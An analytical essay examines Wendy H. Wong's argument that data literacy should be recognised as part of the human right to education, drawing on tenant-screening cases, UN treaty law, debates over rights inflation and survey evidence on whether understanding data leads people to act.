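# Wendy H. Wong's proposal to make data literacy a human right

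## The problem Wong wants data literacy to solve

Wendy H. Wong, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, proposes a human right to data literacy, meaning roughly a basic understanding of how and why companies and governments make and use data about people. She would make it part of the existing right to education. She worries that companies and governments now record nearly everything people do, while most people know too little about the recording to object or ask for different terms.

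Wong argues for a human right to data literacy in chapter 7 of *We, the Data* (MIT Press, 2023), "Data Literacy, or Why We Need Libraries, Not Twitter." Much of the book before that chapter diagnoses problems, with chapters on claims to own data, facial recognition, data about the dead, and the board Meta set up to review its content decisions. The book, written for general readers, won the Balsillie Prize for Public Policy in November 2024, a $60,000 Canadian award for nonfiction that advances policy discussion (Quill and Quire, *Wendy H. Wong wins 2024 Balsillie Prize for Public Policy*, 2024).

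Data is a fairly new subject for Wong. Her website lists two earlier books, *Internal Affairs* (2012) and *The Authority Trap* (2017, with Sarah S. Stroup), both about nongovernmental organizations. She spent nearly two decades studying how such groups turn demands into global norms, which are nonbinding standards of acceptable behavior for states and others. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's interview *We, the Data* (2023), she traces the change of subject to a conversation with a former advisor about what AI was doing to human life. She started reading, "and it scared me." Her earlier work influenced her book on data, which treats data as a matter of who holds power and who can organize against it. Wong calls the book agenda setting, and it should be read that way because it does not draft a law.

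### What makes data sticky

Datafication is the recording, analysis and archiving of everyday human activity as digital data. Wong dates its rapid growth to around the mid-2000s and says it made much of modern AI possible. She grants that railroads and electrification also remade economies, but neither involved recording what each passenger or household did all day.

Wong's running example is the video doorbell. She invents a family, the Madeups, who buy a Ring doorbell from Amazon and like it until the mother counts fifty such devices on a ten-minute walk to the grocery store. Every owner has a decent reason for installing one, but together the devices film everybody who uses the street, including people who have no other way to reach the bus. Ring had also partnered with at least 1,800 US law enforcement agencies by the time Wong wrote, so the footage could reach the police.

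Wong's word for data of this kind is "sticky," like gum on a shoe, and she gives four reasons for it.

Data collectors record mundane things, such as heartbeats, search terms and commutes, which people cannot easily stop producing. These data can still be revealing. In a passage quoted in *On data's 'practical immortality'*, Poon's (2024) review of Wong's book, Wong reports that by 2016 researchers could identify a person using location data from as few as two apps.

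Wong also thinks people may as well assume that data last forever, because although some collectors delete data, outsiders can't tell where the copies went.

Collectors also pool data, sell them and link them with other data to make predictions, and a fact recorded for one purpose is then used in a decision about something else.

Finally, data are co-created, because they exist only if someone does something and someone else wants a record of it.

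Of these properties, permanence and linkage are matters of degree, and a rule about storage or resale could reduce both. Wong herself writes that regulation can make data "less tacky." But co-creation is a claim about what data are, which no regulation would alter, and most of her case against the usual remedies depends on it.

### Rafaela Aldaco's record

The book's most concrete case of harm is Rafaela Aldaco, a single mother of two near Chicago who had won a place in a housing program. The program turned her away when she came to collect her key, because a report from RentGrow, a company that screens tenants for landlords, listed a battery case from when she was eighteen. According to Wong, the courts had expunged the record, but other databases still held it. Aldaco sued RentGrow and lost. The Markup's *When Zombie Data Costs You a Home* (2020) tells much the same story, including the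 packed boxes that she drove to a storage unit.

The appeals court's opinion contradicts the book on the most important point, because it shows that the courts had not erased the record RentGrow passed on. According to Easterbrook (2019), the judge who wrote *Aldaco v. RentGrow, Inc*, Aldaco pleaded guilty in 1996 and completed six months' supervision, and the court then dismissed the charge. She could then have had the record expunged, but she never asked.

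The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on background reports, bars most negative items older than seven years but lets companies report convictions indefinitely. Aldaco argued in court that her supervision under Illinois law was not a conviction. The court held that federal law determines what counts as a conviction and that a guilty plea is enough. RentGrow's report wrongly gave the supervision as sixty months, but the landlord refused anyone with any record of battery or assault, so the mistake did not harm her. She had not complained to RentGrow about the mistake either, and had falsely told the company that the record belonged to somebody else.

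Permanence and linkage still caused the harm. A teenager's guilty plea stayed retrievable for nineteen years and passed from a county courtroom to a private company to a landlord with a blanket rule. The other two kinds of stickiness explain much less. Pleading guilty to battery is hardly a mundane act. The record did need both her conduct and a court to write it down, but the case depended on the legal meaning of "conviction," not on who had a claim to the record.

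Other tenants fit Wong's description better. The Markup explains that police, courts, jails and probation offices each make their own record of the same case, so a jail can still have its record after a court erases its own. Helen Stokes alleged that two senior living centers rejected her over old arrests that no longer legally existed. RealPage, a large screening company, paid more than $1 million in 2018 to settle the class action she led. Brian Miller's report allegedly listed three expunged felonies and mislabeled 26 disciplinary infractions from his time in an Arizona prison as felonies. The problem has continued since Wong's book came out, and the National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do to Regulate Tenant Screening* (2025) still lists sealed and expunged records among the systemic errors. It adds that landlords may see only a score or a thumbs-down, sometimes supposedly produced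 by AI.

Of these people, data literacy might have helped only Aldaco. If she had known how widely court records are shared, she would have had a strong reason to ask for expungement. Community Legal Services, a legal aid group in Philadelphia, argues that a screening company breaks federal law if it reports an expunged case when it should have known better. But Aldaco needed something closer to legal advice than to an understanding of data, and expungement did not protect Stokes, who already had one.

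Pennsylvania addressed the problem by placing requirements on the data collectors. Since 2010, its court administration has sold the state's records to data brokers on condition that they apply free weekly updates, including expungements. It audits the brokers and cuts off those that don't comply. A Community Legal Services attorney told The Markup that errors with expunged or sealed cases had become uncommon in the state as a result. This remedy doesn't depend on tenants' data literacy. Still, its history gives Wong some support, because the court office acted after people noticed that their expunged records were still on public websites and knew whom to call to complain, though they seem to have learned this from being harmed.

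### Why not ownership or privacy?

Wong thinks co-creation rules out solving these problems by giving people ownership of "their" data. Data about a person do not exist until a collector chooses to record them, so neither the person nor the collector can claim to have made them alone. She also dislikes the idea of paying people for data, and told the news service at UBC Okanagan, her campus, that it feels "like selling parts of yourself." She would rather have users pay for apps.

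The argument works against exclusive ownership but is less decisive against shared ownership, since two people who write a song together can both hold rights in it. It also does not obviously count against deletion. Wong lists the "right to be forgotten," a person's claim to have old information removed, among the approaches that co-creation hinders. But expungement already requires erasing a record that no one thought the defendant owned. In the tenant cases, deletion fails because of the number of copies, which is a problem of linkage.

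Wong objects to framing the problem as one of privacy, partly for tactical reasons. When people are told that they are losing privacy, many answer that they have done nothing wrong or that they like the product recommendations, and the conversation ends. She would rather talk about autonomy and dignity, and whether companies treat people as more than a means to profit.

Wong's deeper reason is that data are collective. A record of one shopper is worth little to a company, but records of millions let it sort people into groups and predict what each group will do. One person's disclosure therefore helps the company classify strangers. Viljoen (2021), a legal scholar, reached a similar position in a *Yale Law Journal* article on the law of data governance, which called for a move from individual data-subject rights to more democratic institutions. The collective nature of data seems a stronger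 reason than co-creation to doubt individual remedies, because even a person who fully owned her data would have no say over what a company infers about her from everyone else's.

Opting out also fails, because losing one user barely affects a collector, while the user gives up services that are hard to live without. Wong thinks consent forms do little more than pass responsibility to people who will click "agree" anyway, and some people, like the pedestrians outside the Madeups' house, never see a form.

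### Four values instead of a list of rights

Wong focuses on the values behind human rights rather than asking what datafication does to each of the dozens of rights already in human rights law. She told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that those answers would change as AI advances, and she wanted tools that would last longer. She takes the values from René Cassin, one of the drafters of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He pictured the declaration as a portico, the columned porch of a temple, held up by four values: liberty, dignity, equality and brotherhood. Wong renames the first "autonomy" and the last "community."

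Wong defines autonomy, dignity, equality and community loosely, and admits that simple definitions are impossible. Autonomy is making choices freely and acting on them. Dignity concerns a person's worth, both in their own eyes and in how others treat them. Equality means freedom from discrimination and a minimum standard of treatment, and community concerns belonging. In her summary of *We, the Data* for the Next Big Idea Club, a book-recommendation service, Wong connects these values to the stickiness of data. Permanence and linkage threaten dignity because no one can foresee how a collector will later use a record. The imbalance between the people recorded and those who record them is a problem of equality. She argues that these values have until now been based on protecting people's bodies, and that datafication can erode them without physically touching anyone.

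The four values are too abstract to settle many disputes. When the Madeups argue about their doorbell, the father appeals to the safety of the neighborhood and the mother to the freedom of people walking past, and both could fairly say that they are defending community. Wong sides with the mother, writing that technologies like this one, which "sometimes feel wrong, are indeed wrong." To reach that conclusion from the four values, she would also need to say how to rank them when they conflict.

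Al Akbar (2026), in *Kolonisasi Kewargaan Digital*, an Indonesian review of the book, argues that stickiness describes how data cling to people without fully explaining why that should carry so much moral and political weight. Wong writes, for example, that if data are sticky to humans, humans "ought also be sticky to data," meaning that collectors should not handle data about people as mere objects. But a fact about how data behave cannot alone create a duty. The duty has to come from the four values, which support it more easily for Stokes's arrest record than for a smart thermostat reading. Al Akbar suggests treating data as traces of lived, bodily experience, which would extend the concern to nearly everything recorded. That may be too broad, since Wong accepts that societies depend on knowing things about people.

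### From data subject to data stakeholder

Laws and technology companies usually call the person described by data a "data subject." Wong objects to the passivity this term implies. To a political scientist, a subject is someone who lives under rules without a citizen's part in making them, and she told The Creative Process, in *Does privacy exist anymore?*, that the term suggests "you can't help but have this happen to you." European data protection law does, however, give data subjects rights, including rights to see and correct data. "Data citizen" would be better, but states have largely let Big Tech lead on datafication, and nobody is a citizen of a corporation. Few people can afford to be shareholders with any influence, but everyone can be a stakeholder, someone with a recognized interest in how collectors gather and use data and a right to be heard about it.

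Wong gives two reasons for that entitlement. One is that data cannot exist without the people they describe. This is true, but it proves little about how much say those people should have, since data cannot exist without the collector either. The better reason is that people already have human rights, and datafication affects what those rights protect.

People who have a stake in datafication do not necessarily act on it. The movements that Wong studied earlier in her career had members who knew what they had in common, but datafication sorts people into groups that they did not choose and usually cannot see. A tenant whom a screening score marks as risky, for example, has no way to find others with the same mark and may not know that the score exists. People cannot act on a stake they do not know they have, and data literacy is meant to help them recognize it. Wong also names a second obstacle.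 Organizing takes time and money, and it is hardest when the affected group is as large as humanity, so even people who understand their position may each wait for somebody else to begin.

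## What the right would contain and how it extends the right to education

Wong explained data literacy most fully in her October 2023 interview with the Schwartz Reisman Institute. She used the term to mean understanding why computers and smartphones "do what they do," including why algorithms give people the information they give, rather than knowing how to use the devices. Using ChatGPT as her example, she said a data-literate user knows that before the chatbot answers anyone, people have decided what kinds of data to use, how to program the algorithms and what assumptions to build into the model. She doesn't think everyone needs to become a data scientist, and said, "If you demystify the process, that's a huge step."

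A case in the book's opening chapter shows what this knowledge might cover. Samantha Johnson was looking for an apartment in Oregon in 2018 when automated background reports attributed burglary in Minnesota and drug dealing in Kentucky to her. Her name is common, and the software had lumped her together with five other women, one of them in jail at the time. Somebody had chosen which records to search and how closely a person had to match them. A data-literate applicant would suspect this and know what to dispute. She would still need a landlord willing to listen, and Wong calls Johnson lucky to have found one.

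In her Next Big Idea Club summary, Wong describes data literacy more broadly, to include how to make data, how to use them and what follows from creating them. Making a dataset is a practical skill, and it takes longer to teach than the idea that people make choices when they create data. Wong says community programs already show that people can learn the basics without technical training. But she doesn't set a level at which a person counts as literate in either the interview or the summary, which becomes a problem once a government owes people literacy as a right.

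### Data literacy and digital literacy

Seven months before the interview, Wong and Valérie Kindarji, then a doctoral student in political science at the University of Toronto, had argued for something similar, which they called digital literacy. *Digital literacy will be key in a world transformed by AI* (Kindarji and Wong, 2023), published in the *Globe and Mail*, defined it as "a skillset and conceptual framework" for functioning in a world full of technology. Digital literacy, in this sense, covers finding, judging and managing information, using tools that run on algorithms, and understanding in general terms how those tools produce answers.

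The last item overlaps almost entirely with data literacy. The bigger difference is that Kindarji and Wong treat citizens as recipients of what AI produces, who should be "discerning consumers of information," while the book treats people as the source of data. Data literacy therefore also includes knowing what a doorbell or a phone records about them, even if they never use a chatbot. In a passage of the book that Poon quotes, Wong also complains that discussions of digital literacies have focused on what individuals can do and neglected communities, governments and companies. She doesn't always distinguish the terms, though. The British Columbia Library Association's *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, a notice for her November 2025 talk to library workers, advertises a discussion of data literacy and then describes the book as a case for digital literacy.

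Kindarji and Wong ask for legislation and investment in programs, but they never call digital literacy a right. Their article discusses rights, such as freedom of expression, only as things that bad information damages, and it treats literacy as a policy that would help protect them.

Wong's 2023 definitions center on data and prediction, and they don't address whether that account still explains the AI agents of 2026, which carry out tasks over many steps. Kindarji and Wong called AI systems "prediction machines," and Wong told UBC Okanagan that an AI is only as good as the information people feed it. That still describes part of an agent, since companies build agents on models that learned from enormous amounts of text. But companies also train these models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and what an agent does for its user depends on which accounts and files it can open and what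 instructions it encounters while working. Someone who knew only that AI predicts from past data wouldn't know what to check before giving an agent access to their email. Wong's emphasis on the choices behind an output applies better to agents, because people also choose what to reward and when the agent must ask permission.

### From education to data literacy

Wong's legal argument is short, and it can be set out in four steps:

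1. Everyone has a right to education.
2. Education includes the literacy people need to function in society, which has so far meant words and numbers.
3. Companies and governments now turn most of life into data, so functioning in society takes some understanding of data.
4. The right to education therefore includes data literacy.

The right to education is already well established. Article 26 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone this right, makes elementary schooling free and compulsory, and directs education toward "the full development of the human personality" and respect for human rights. The declaration is not a treaty, but the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) is. Its Article 13 requires ratifying states to provide free, compulsory primary education, move toward free secondary and higher education, and encourage "fundamental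 education" for people who missed or never finished primary school. Article 13 also adds an aim that the declaration lacks, to "enable all persons to participate effectively in a free society." This aim suits Wong's proposal better than anything in Article 26, because she wants data literacy to turn people from data subjects into participants.

Neither article mentions literacy, so step 2 needs further support. It comes from *General Comment No. 13* (1999), in which the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the group of experts that monitors the Covenant, interpreted Article 13. Such comments don't bind states, but they influence arguments about what a treaty means. The committee wrote that everyone has a right to satisfy their "basic learning needs," a term it took from a declaration that 155 government delegations adopted in Jomtien, Thailand, in 1990. These needs include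 literacy, numeracy and problem solving, along with the knowledge people require to live in dignity and make informed decisions. The committee set no age limit, which matters for Wong's proposal because most of the people whose data companies collect left school long ago.

The same comment says education must be available, accessible, acceptable and adaptable, and adaptability fits her argument best. It means that education has to keep pace with society, so governments must design and fund curricula that reflect "the contemporary needs of students in a changing world." The committee added that an introduction to technology belongs in everyone's general education, not only in vocational courses. It wrote this several years before the growth in datafication that Wong describes, but a government would struggle to explain why adaptability covers other technology and leaves out data.

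However, adaptability doesn't determine which subjects people need. Step 3 is the weak step here, because people function perfectly well with technologies they don't understand. Someone who can't read will struggle with their first job application, but someone who knows nothing about data collection can use a phone all day. If "function" means getting by, step 3 is false for most people. It is much more plausible if "function" means making informed decisions and participating effectively, the standards in the Jomtien declaration and the Covenant. On that reading, Wong has to show both that data collection is everywhere and that understanding it helps people participate.

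### A new right or a new reading of an old one?

Wong's wording supports reading data literacy either as a new right or as an extension of the right to education. Some of it sounds like a new right. She introduces chapter 7 as "a declaration for all of us to consider data literacy a human right," and her Next Big Idea Club summary calls for "a human right—a universal entitlement—to data literacy." A student at her October 2023 book launch reported, in an article published by the University of Toronto, that Wong said new human rights must be created to generate debate.

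Yet immediately after announcing the declaration, Wong describes it as "expanding on the existing right to education." She told the Schwartz Reisman Institute the same thing, and the notice for her 2025 library talk also refers to the right to education. She seems to want a new interpretation of that right, with its own name so that people can campaign for it.

Jimoh (2024), in *The Status of “New Rights” Before the African Human Rights Commission*, distinguishes freestanding new rights from derivative ones, which lawyers derive from existing rights. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, for example, derived rights to food and to water and sanitation from other rights in the African Charter. A right to data literacy could be derived in the same way from the right to education in Article 13 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights.

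A freestanding right to data literacy would need either a new treaty, which would bind only the states that ratified it, or a UN General Assembly resolution, which is generally not binding. Reading Article 13 to include data literacy would add it to duties governments already have. They would have to take "deliberate, concrete and targeted" steps toward it, and would probably have to include it, with benchmarks for progress, in the national education strategy that the committee requires. The committee also presumes that deliberate cutbacks violate the right unless a government can justify them, a protection that the programs Kindarji and Wong asked for would not have.

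The strength of the duty would depend on who is learning. Governments must provide primary education for everyone immediately, but for secondary and adult education they need only take steps as resources allow. Data literacy in primary schools would therefore have a firmer legal basis than classes for adults, even though adults make most of the decisions that affect data collection at home, such as signing a lease or installing a video doorbell. The United States, home to many of the largest data collectors, signed the Covenant but has never ratified it, so Article 13 would not oblige it to teach data literacy under any interpretation.

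The committee has expanded Article 13 before. In 1999 it decided that gender equality and respect for the environment were implicit in the aims of education, although the article mentions neither. To justify this, it cited later international texts with very wide support, including the Jomtien declaration and the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which had 191 states parties. The same justification for data literacy would depend on whether it has comparable support.

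### What UN bodies have said since 2024

UN bodies have endorsed something close to data literacy, but usually as a policy goal and with more focus on using technology well than on understanding how data are created. Farida Shaheed (2024), the UN's special rapporteur on the right to education, called for training students and educators to use AI responsibly. According to Global Issues' *Global education must integrate AI, centred on humanity* (2025), Secretary-General António Guterres wanted all users to be guaranteed the knowledge to use AI "smartly, safely and ethically." According to the same article, UNESCO's competency frameworks for learners and teachers were expected to help people keep control of the technology. The UN Human Rights Council's *The right to education* (2025), a draft resolution from 38 states, urged governments to increase everyone's "digital, media and information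 literacy." It placed this literacy under the right to education without calling it a right.

*Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, comes closer to Wong's reasoning. It describes literacy as a universal right that has to evolve, and lists digital literacy alongside traditional skills as a priority.

The most detailed treatment, UNESCO's *The right to education* (2025), is less helpful to Wong. It compares the binding treaties, finds no provision on digital literacy skills, and calls for a stronger legal framework, partly because the main treaties on education date from the 1960s. The missing provision is compatible with Wong's proposal, since a reinterpretation is only necessary where the text is silent, and the foreword argues that the right "must once again be reinterpreted." But the call for a stronger framework suggests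 that UNESCO doesn't regard the existing right's adaptability as sufficient. The report also finds no international standards on data processing in education, so it identifies a need for rules on data collectors as well as for better-informed learners.

Together, these statements would give the committee some basis for interpreting Article 13 to include digital literacy. The committee would have less basis for including Wong's more demanding version, in which people learn why algorithms do what they do.

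### Too many rights?

Some human rights lawyers would resist adding any new right to the list. Alston (1984), in *Conjuring Up New Human Rights*, warned that the General Assembly's authority to say what counts as a human right was "in serious danger of being undermined." He reasoned that the more often states have to endorse new rights, the more blasé they become, until they vote for them as little more than a favor to an ally. The proposals he listed included a right to sleep. Michael Ignatieff, a later critic whom Jimoh cites, argues that calling every good thing a right weakens the "defensible core of rights."

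Jimoh counts more than fifty rights that scholars have proposed and that await recognition. States have been much more selective. By Jimoh's count, the General Assembly recognized only two new rights in twelve years: water and sanitation in 2010, and a clean, healthy and sustainable environment in 2022. The second passed with 161 votes in favor and none against. This is some evidence that the inflation of rights Alston feared has mostly been limited to academic writing.

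Two years after Alston's article, the UN General Assembly (1986) adopted resolution 41/120, *Setting international standards in the field of human rights*, without a vote. The resolution gives five guidelines for new human rights instruments. The Assembly only invited states to "bear in mind" these guidelines, so Jimoh overstates their force by treating them as conditions that a new right must meet. The guidelines are still a reasonable test, and Wong's proposal gets a mixed result.

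A new instrument should be consistent with existing human rights law, be fundamental in character, and derive from human dignity. A right to data literacy plainly meets the first criterion. Even if data literacy is only a means to other things, that need not disqualify it, because the same is true of much of education, which the committee calls both a right in itself and a means of realizing other rights.

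Precision is the biggest difficulty. The Assembly wanted rights that give rise to "identifiable and practicable rights and obligations," but understanding AI "at a basic level" is too vague for a ministry to know what to teach or for a court to decide when the ministry has failed. Implementation is easier, at least for a reinterpretation, because governments that ratified the Covenant already report to the committee. A right to data literacy does not yet have broad international support, though digital literacy has a good deal of it.

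The same resolution also called on states to give priority to implementing the standards they already have, which may be the most awkward point for Wong. According to the draft resolution before the UN Human Rights Council, 754 million young people and adults aren't literate, and more than 250 million children and young people are out of school. A poor country could reasonably decide to teach reading first. Wong could reply that companies also collect data about people who can't read. This makes the need for data literacy more urgent, but it doesn't reduce the cost of teachers.

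Wong's reply to doubts about a right is political. Without a universal entitlement, she argues, a few data collectors will race ahead and leave most people behind. Naming a right also gives people something to argue about. In the book, Wong describes norms as focal points around which "discussion can begin and policy can be made," and credits the global norms against torture and land mines to activists who set the agenda. That is a good reason to campaign for data literacy, but it only partly answers Alston, who complained about rights that states endorse as gestures. A legal duty eventually has to be more specific than a slogan that starts a debate.

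As a reinterpretation of the right to education, Wong's proposal avoids most of Alston's objection, because states wouldn't have to vote on a new right. But the right to education could itself become inflated, because the four steps of her argument would work about as well for financial literacy, health literacy or the legal literacy that Rafaela Aldaco lacked. UNESCO already lists sustainable development, global citizenship, human rights and health among the subjects that no treaty gives people a right to learn about.

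Wong's best defense is her comparison of data literacy with reading and arithmetic, which schools treat as basic because people need them for almost everything else. Data literacy might qualify for the same reason, since renting a home, seeing a doctor and looking for work now all involve someone's database. To make that case to the committee, she would need to specify what people should know by the time they leave school and what adults who have already left could demand.

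## How literacy is supposed to give people a say over data and AI

Wong wants people to understand data so that they can change how companies and governments use it. Her opening chapter and interviews suggest how this would happen. People would learn how collectors turn their lives into data (datafication), realize that they have a stake in it, find others in the same position, and agree on what to ask for. Campaigners would repeat the demand until it became a norm, and governments and companies would eventually write rules to match. Wong thinks someone has to start this process deliberately, because using phones and apps doesn't teach people what datafication does.

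### From understanding to organizing

The main obstacle is what political scientists call a collective action problem. Better data rules would benefit even people who did nothing to win them, so each person can leave the work to others. Wong says organizers spend time and money, and may also suffer socially and have to coordinate people from very different backgrounds.

Wong bases her solution on her earlier research on nongovernmental organizations. Someone has to take on the burden of organizing, either because they expect to gain from it or because they think it is right. Scholars of international relations call these people norm entrepreneurs: campaigners who promote an idea until it catches on in a few places and then globally. Wong says campaigners need to know what they are asking for, and that human rights campaigners do best when they say the same thing everywhere.

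This solution makes it less obvious why everyone needs data literacy. The campaign against land mines, which Wong cites as a success, didn't depend on the public knowing how mines work. Wong could reply that anyone can see what a mine does, whereas campaigners would struggle to mobilize tenants who don't know they were denied an apartment because of a screening score.

Literacy only partly solves this. In her interview with the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Wong asked how people can "act politically" if they don't know which groups algorithms have put them in. A data-literate tenant would suspect that she has a score, but she would still need a rule requiring the screening company to tell her what it is. So at least one rule may have to be in place before people can do the organizing that Wong expects to produce rules.

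Such a rule would also depend on literacy. Yates and Carmi (2024), in *Developing and Delivering Data Literacy*, point out that Europeans already have legal rights over data, but can exercise them only if they understand how organizations use data. Lawyers can sometimes organize people instead, through a class action like the one Helen Stokes led against RealPage, which can cover people who have the same complaint but have never met.

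### What Claire Madeup can and can't do

Wong's story of the Madeups and their video doorbell is a good test of data literacy, though she doesn't present it as one, because Claire, the mother, already knows far more than any school could promise to teach everyone. She teaches high school math and used to develop software at a startup.

Claire still let her teenage twins talk her into buying the doorbell, and the family widened the area it covers after neighbors complained about stolen parcels. She changed her mind only after counting fifty doorbells on her way to the grocery store. Her technical background hadn't prompted her to count them, though it may have helped her see what the number meant.

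Claire's knowledge becomes more useful once she is worried. She wonders where the footage goes, and she can switch off her own doorbell's recording. Her son Jack objects that this would leave the family with an expensive ordinary doorbell, and that the surveillance would end only if every other owner did the same. His twin, Corey, thinks someone should start. Claire has taught many of the neighborhood's children, some of whom are now adults living nearby, and Corey suggests that she could persuade people, which would make her a norm entrepreneur on one street.

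Claire would have an easier job than most campaigners because she can see the devices and knows some of the neighbors. But she can't convince her husband, Jason, who has heard all her reasons. When Jason blogs about the argument, his readers split too, and one threatens to publish his private information. Understanding data lets people argue about the right question, but they can still disagree about it. The doorbells also mostly benefit their owners, while most of the surveillance falls on people walking past. A rule limiting how much of the street a doorbell may film would cover all fifty doorbells without Claire having to persuade each owner.

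Ring's actual history is somewhat encouraging, because public pressure changed the terms for every doorbell owner. Police departments could once use a Ring portal to ask owners directly for footage, without a warrant. Wong reports that in 2021, after repeated investigations and criticism, Ring made police post their requests publicly in its Neighbors app. Police with a warrant can still get footage from Ring when an owner refuses. Wong's account credits the 2021 change to investigators and critics rather than to a more data-literate public.

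### Informed voters

In their 2023 *Globe and Mail* article, Kindarji and Wong link literacy to democracy, which depends on what citizens know and choose. Chatbots can distort the information behind those choices. Kindarji and Wong worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment over a person's, and about social media algorithms that sort people into camps that hardly speak to each other. Citizens who know roughly how these systems produce answers should be harder to mislead, even if they never find others whom an algorithm has classified in the same way.

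This is a good argument for digital literacy, but literacy gives people a say over data only if data policy decides elections. A well-informed voter may reasonably care more about housing or hospitals.

Kindarji and Wong also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said on a podcast that "people need to be included early." They agree, but add that it remains open on whose terms this should happen, with what background knowledge and with which developers. The terms matter because a company that invites the public in can also decide what to ask. Wong raised a similar problem in her interview seven months later, when she criticized US policymakers for asking AI companies to define AI, since the companies have a stake in the definition. Literacy might help people notice that a consultation has left out the question they care about, but it wouldn't give them the power to add it.

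### Big Tech as a government of sorts

Wong thinks Big Tech companies already govern people who never voted for them. In *Big Tech*, Wong (2024) uses "governance" to mean creating and maintaining social order, which both companies and states can do. Twitter did so when it limited posts to 140 characters, and Apple did so when it took a 30% commission from app developers, who had to accept its terms to reach iPhone owners.

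Her main example is Meta, whose rules on acceptable posts apply to between three and four billion people. In 2020 Meta's Oversight Board began reviewing the company's decisions to remove or restore posts, drawing on human rights law. Its rulings on individual cases are binding. For example, it upheld Facebook's ban on Donald Trump after the January 6 attack on the US Capitol but asked the company to limit the ban, and Facebook set it at two years. By February 2023 the board had decided 34 cases, which is very few for a company of Meta's size.

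The board can still be useful to campaigners. Carmi and Nakou (2025) interviewed staff from four digital rights organizations for *Building data citizenship and learning to resist in the datafied society*. One interviewee had found the board helpful in pressing Meta to change a policy.

In 2025 Wong drew a sharper distinction between authority, which people accept as rightful, and power, which makes people do what they otherwise wouldn't. In the abstract for her November lecture at UBC (2025), she argued that political scientists normally expect governors other than states to rely on authority, but that Big Tech relies on power because its products are so embedded in modern life. McMaster University's *Research in Progress Seminar* (2025), the announcement of another of her talks, identifies data and platforms as the sources of that power.

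If Wong is right about this, norms will probably do less than she hopes. Campaigners can shame an organization that needs public respect, but a company that people can't do without has less to lose. App developers, including Spotify and *Fortnite* maker Epic Games, complained about Apple for years before regulators in Europe, the United States and elsewhere began to curb its practices. Collective action is easiest for a few companies with a lot of money at stake. It would be harder for Meta's billions of users, because most of them have little to gain individually from a campaign.

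Wong's recent work puts more emphasis on regulation. According to Carleton University, she challenged policymakers and citizens in a lecture there to "govern the governors." In her September 2025 Woods Lecture, she argued that useful regulation of AI has to focus on how pervasive data are. Her website lists a January 2026 opinion article headlined "It's time Big Tech is held accountable for governing our lives." In *Canadian English rights to Wendy Wong's MIRRORED STATES*, CookeMcDermid announces a book on how Western democracies should govern these companies. Wong (2026), in *Canada's AI strategy reads like old news*, criticized the Canadian government for promoting AI before working out how to govern it.

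In 2023, Wong called data literacy "probably the most important, large-scale, long-term solution." She later told a panel that public education can help people push for stronger policies, according to the University of Toronto's *Experts discuss AI, data and human rights at U of T event* (2025). She still supports literacy, but it now looks more like a way to build support for regulation.

### Do data-literate people act?

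Wong's argument assumes that people who understand data collection are more likely to do something about it. Yates, Carmi and colleagues (2021) provide some of the most relevant evidence in *Me and My Big Data*. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,542 people in the UK and held 14 focus groups with 69 people. From the survey they identified five types of internet user, plus non-users. They also asked which of eleven kinds of data people might be sharing with platforms or giving off without meaning to.

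| Type of user | Kinds of data identified, out of 11 | Uncomfortable with companies sharing data with third parties | Level of data participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive, political | 7 | 66% | Much higher than average |
| Extensive, non-political | 8 | 63% | Much higher than average |
| General, limited social media | 7 | 74% | Average |
| Social and entertainment media | 4 | 61% | Below average |
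| Limited | 2 | 71% | Lowest |

"Data participation" includes joining debates about data, activism, and helping others with data. The two groups with the highest data literacy scores participated most, as Wong would hope. But the general users could identify as many kinds of data as the extensive political users, yet their participation was only average. The extensive non-political users knew slightly more than the extensive political users but were less likely to take political or civic action online.

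The non-political group was also the happiest with companies collecting data to benefit consumers. Depending on the question, 48% to 59% approved, compared with 36% to 50% of the political group. Apparently some people who understand the exchange of data for benefits like it. The limited users, who knew least, were more uneasy about third-party sharing than either extensive group, so people don't need much data literacy to dislike what companies do with data.

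The survey can't show that literacy causes participation. Younger, better-educated people in higher-status occupations tended to score higher on data literacy, and those advantages could explain why they participate more. Yates and colleagues also questioned people only once, rather than following them as they learned.

In the focus groups, people called data collection "creepy" and "horrid," and some had changed their habits or avoided platforms. But Yates and colleagues found that people generally didn't take sustained action to protect their data or assert their rights. Even the most engaged found it difficult, partly because they needed to keep using the platforms. Yates and colleagues also found that people learn a lot from friends, relatives and coworkers, so a neighbor like Claire might teach more people than a course would. This fits Wong's view that literacy matters most within communities.

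The campaigners whom Carmi and Nakou interviewed had seen the same gap. They said that many people find the harms of data collection abstract until they experience something like fraud or the media cover a case. One said that some people had moved to Signal, an encrypted messaging app, but that there had been no mass move away from the big services. Carmi and Nakou chose the four organizations to show a range of experience, not to represent the field, so their interviews are better evidence of why campaigns struggle than of how often they do. The campaigners also found it hard to describe an ideal world, which is a problem if, as Wong says, a movement has to know what it wants.

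The most useful evidence would come from teaching data literacy to one group and comparing it months later with a similar group that hadn't taken the course. Researchers would check whether the first group had filed more complaints, joined more campaigns or put more pressure on politicians. Neither the UK survey nor Carmi and Nakou's interviews made this comparison, so they don't show how much a universal right to data literacy would change what people do.

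### Who carries the burden?

Pinney (2020), in *Is literacy what we need in an unequal society?*, questions how useful the idea of literacy is when data help to create and reproduce inequality, and argues that different uses of the word carry different assumptions about power. This matters for Wong's proposal because a person can understand a decision and still be unable to change it. Carmi and Yates (2023), in *Data Citizenship*, are closer to Wong. They argue that people's ignorance of how the digital world works worsens the imbalance of power between them and big technology companies. Both arguments can be true, since ignorance could weaken people even if knowledge alone isn't enough to give them power.

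Literacy programs may also make individuals responsible for problems that companies create. One of Carmi and Nakou's interviewees called this a "culture of responsibilizing," in which people must acquire media, data, digital, health and financial literacy because "there's no safety net of any kind that people can rely on." Participants in the UK focus groups were as likely to blame their own lack of skill or vigilance as to blame the companies, which suggests that many people already think this way. A right to data literacy could reinforce this if companies could argue that educated customers knew what they were agreeing to.

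This objection applies more strongly to the 2023 article than to the book. Kindarji and Wong said that technology was moving faster than governments could regulate it and proposed giving citizens the knowledge "to cope." In the book, Wong criticizes that focus on individuals and writes that "we don't stop at data literacy."

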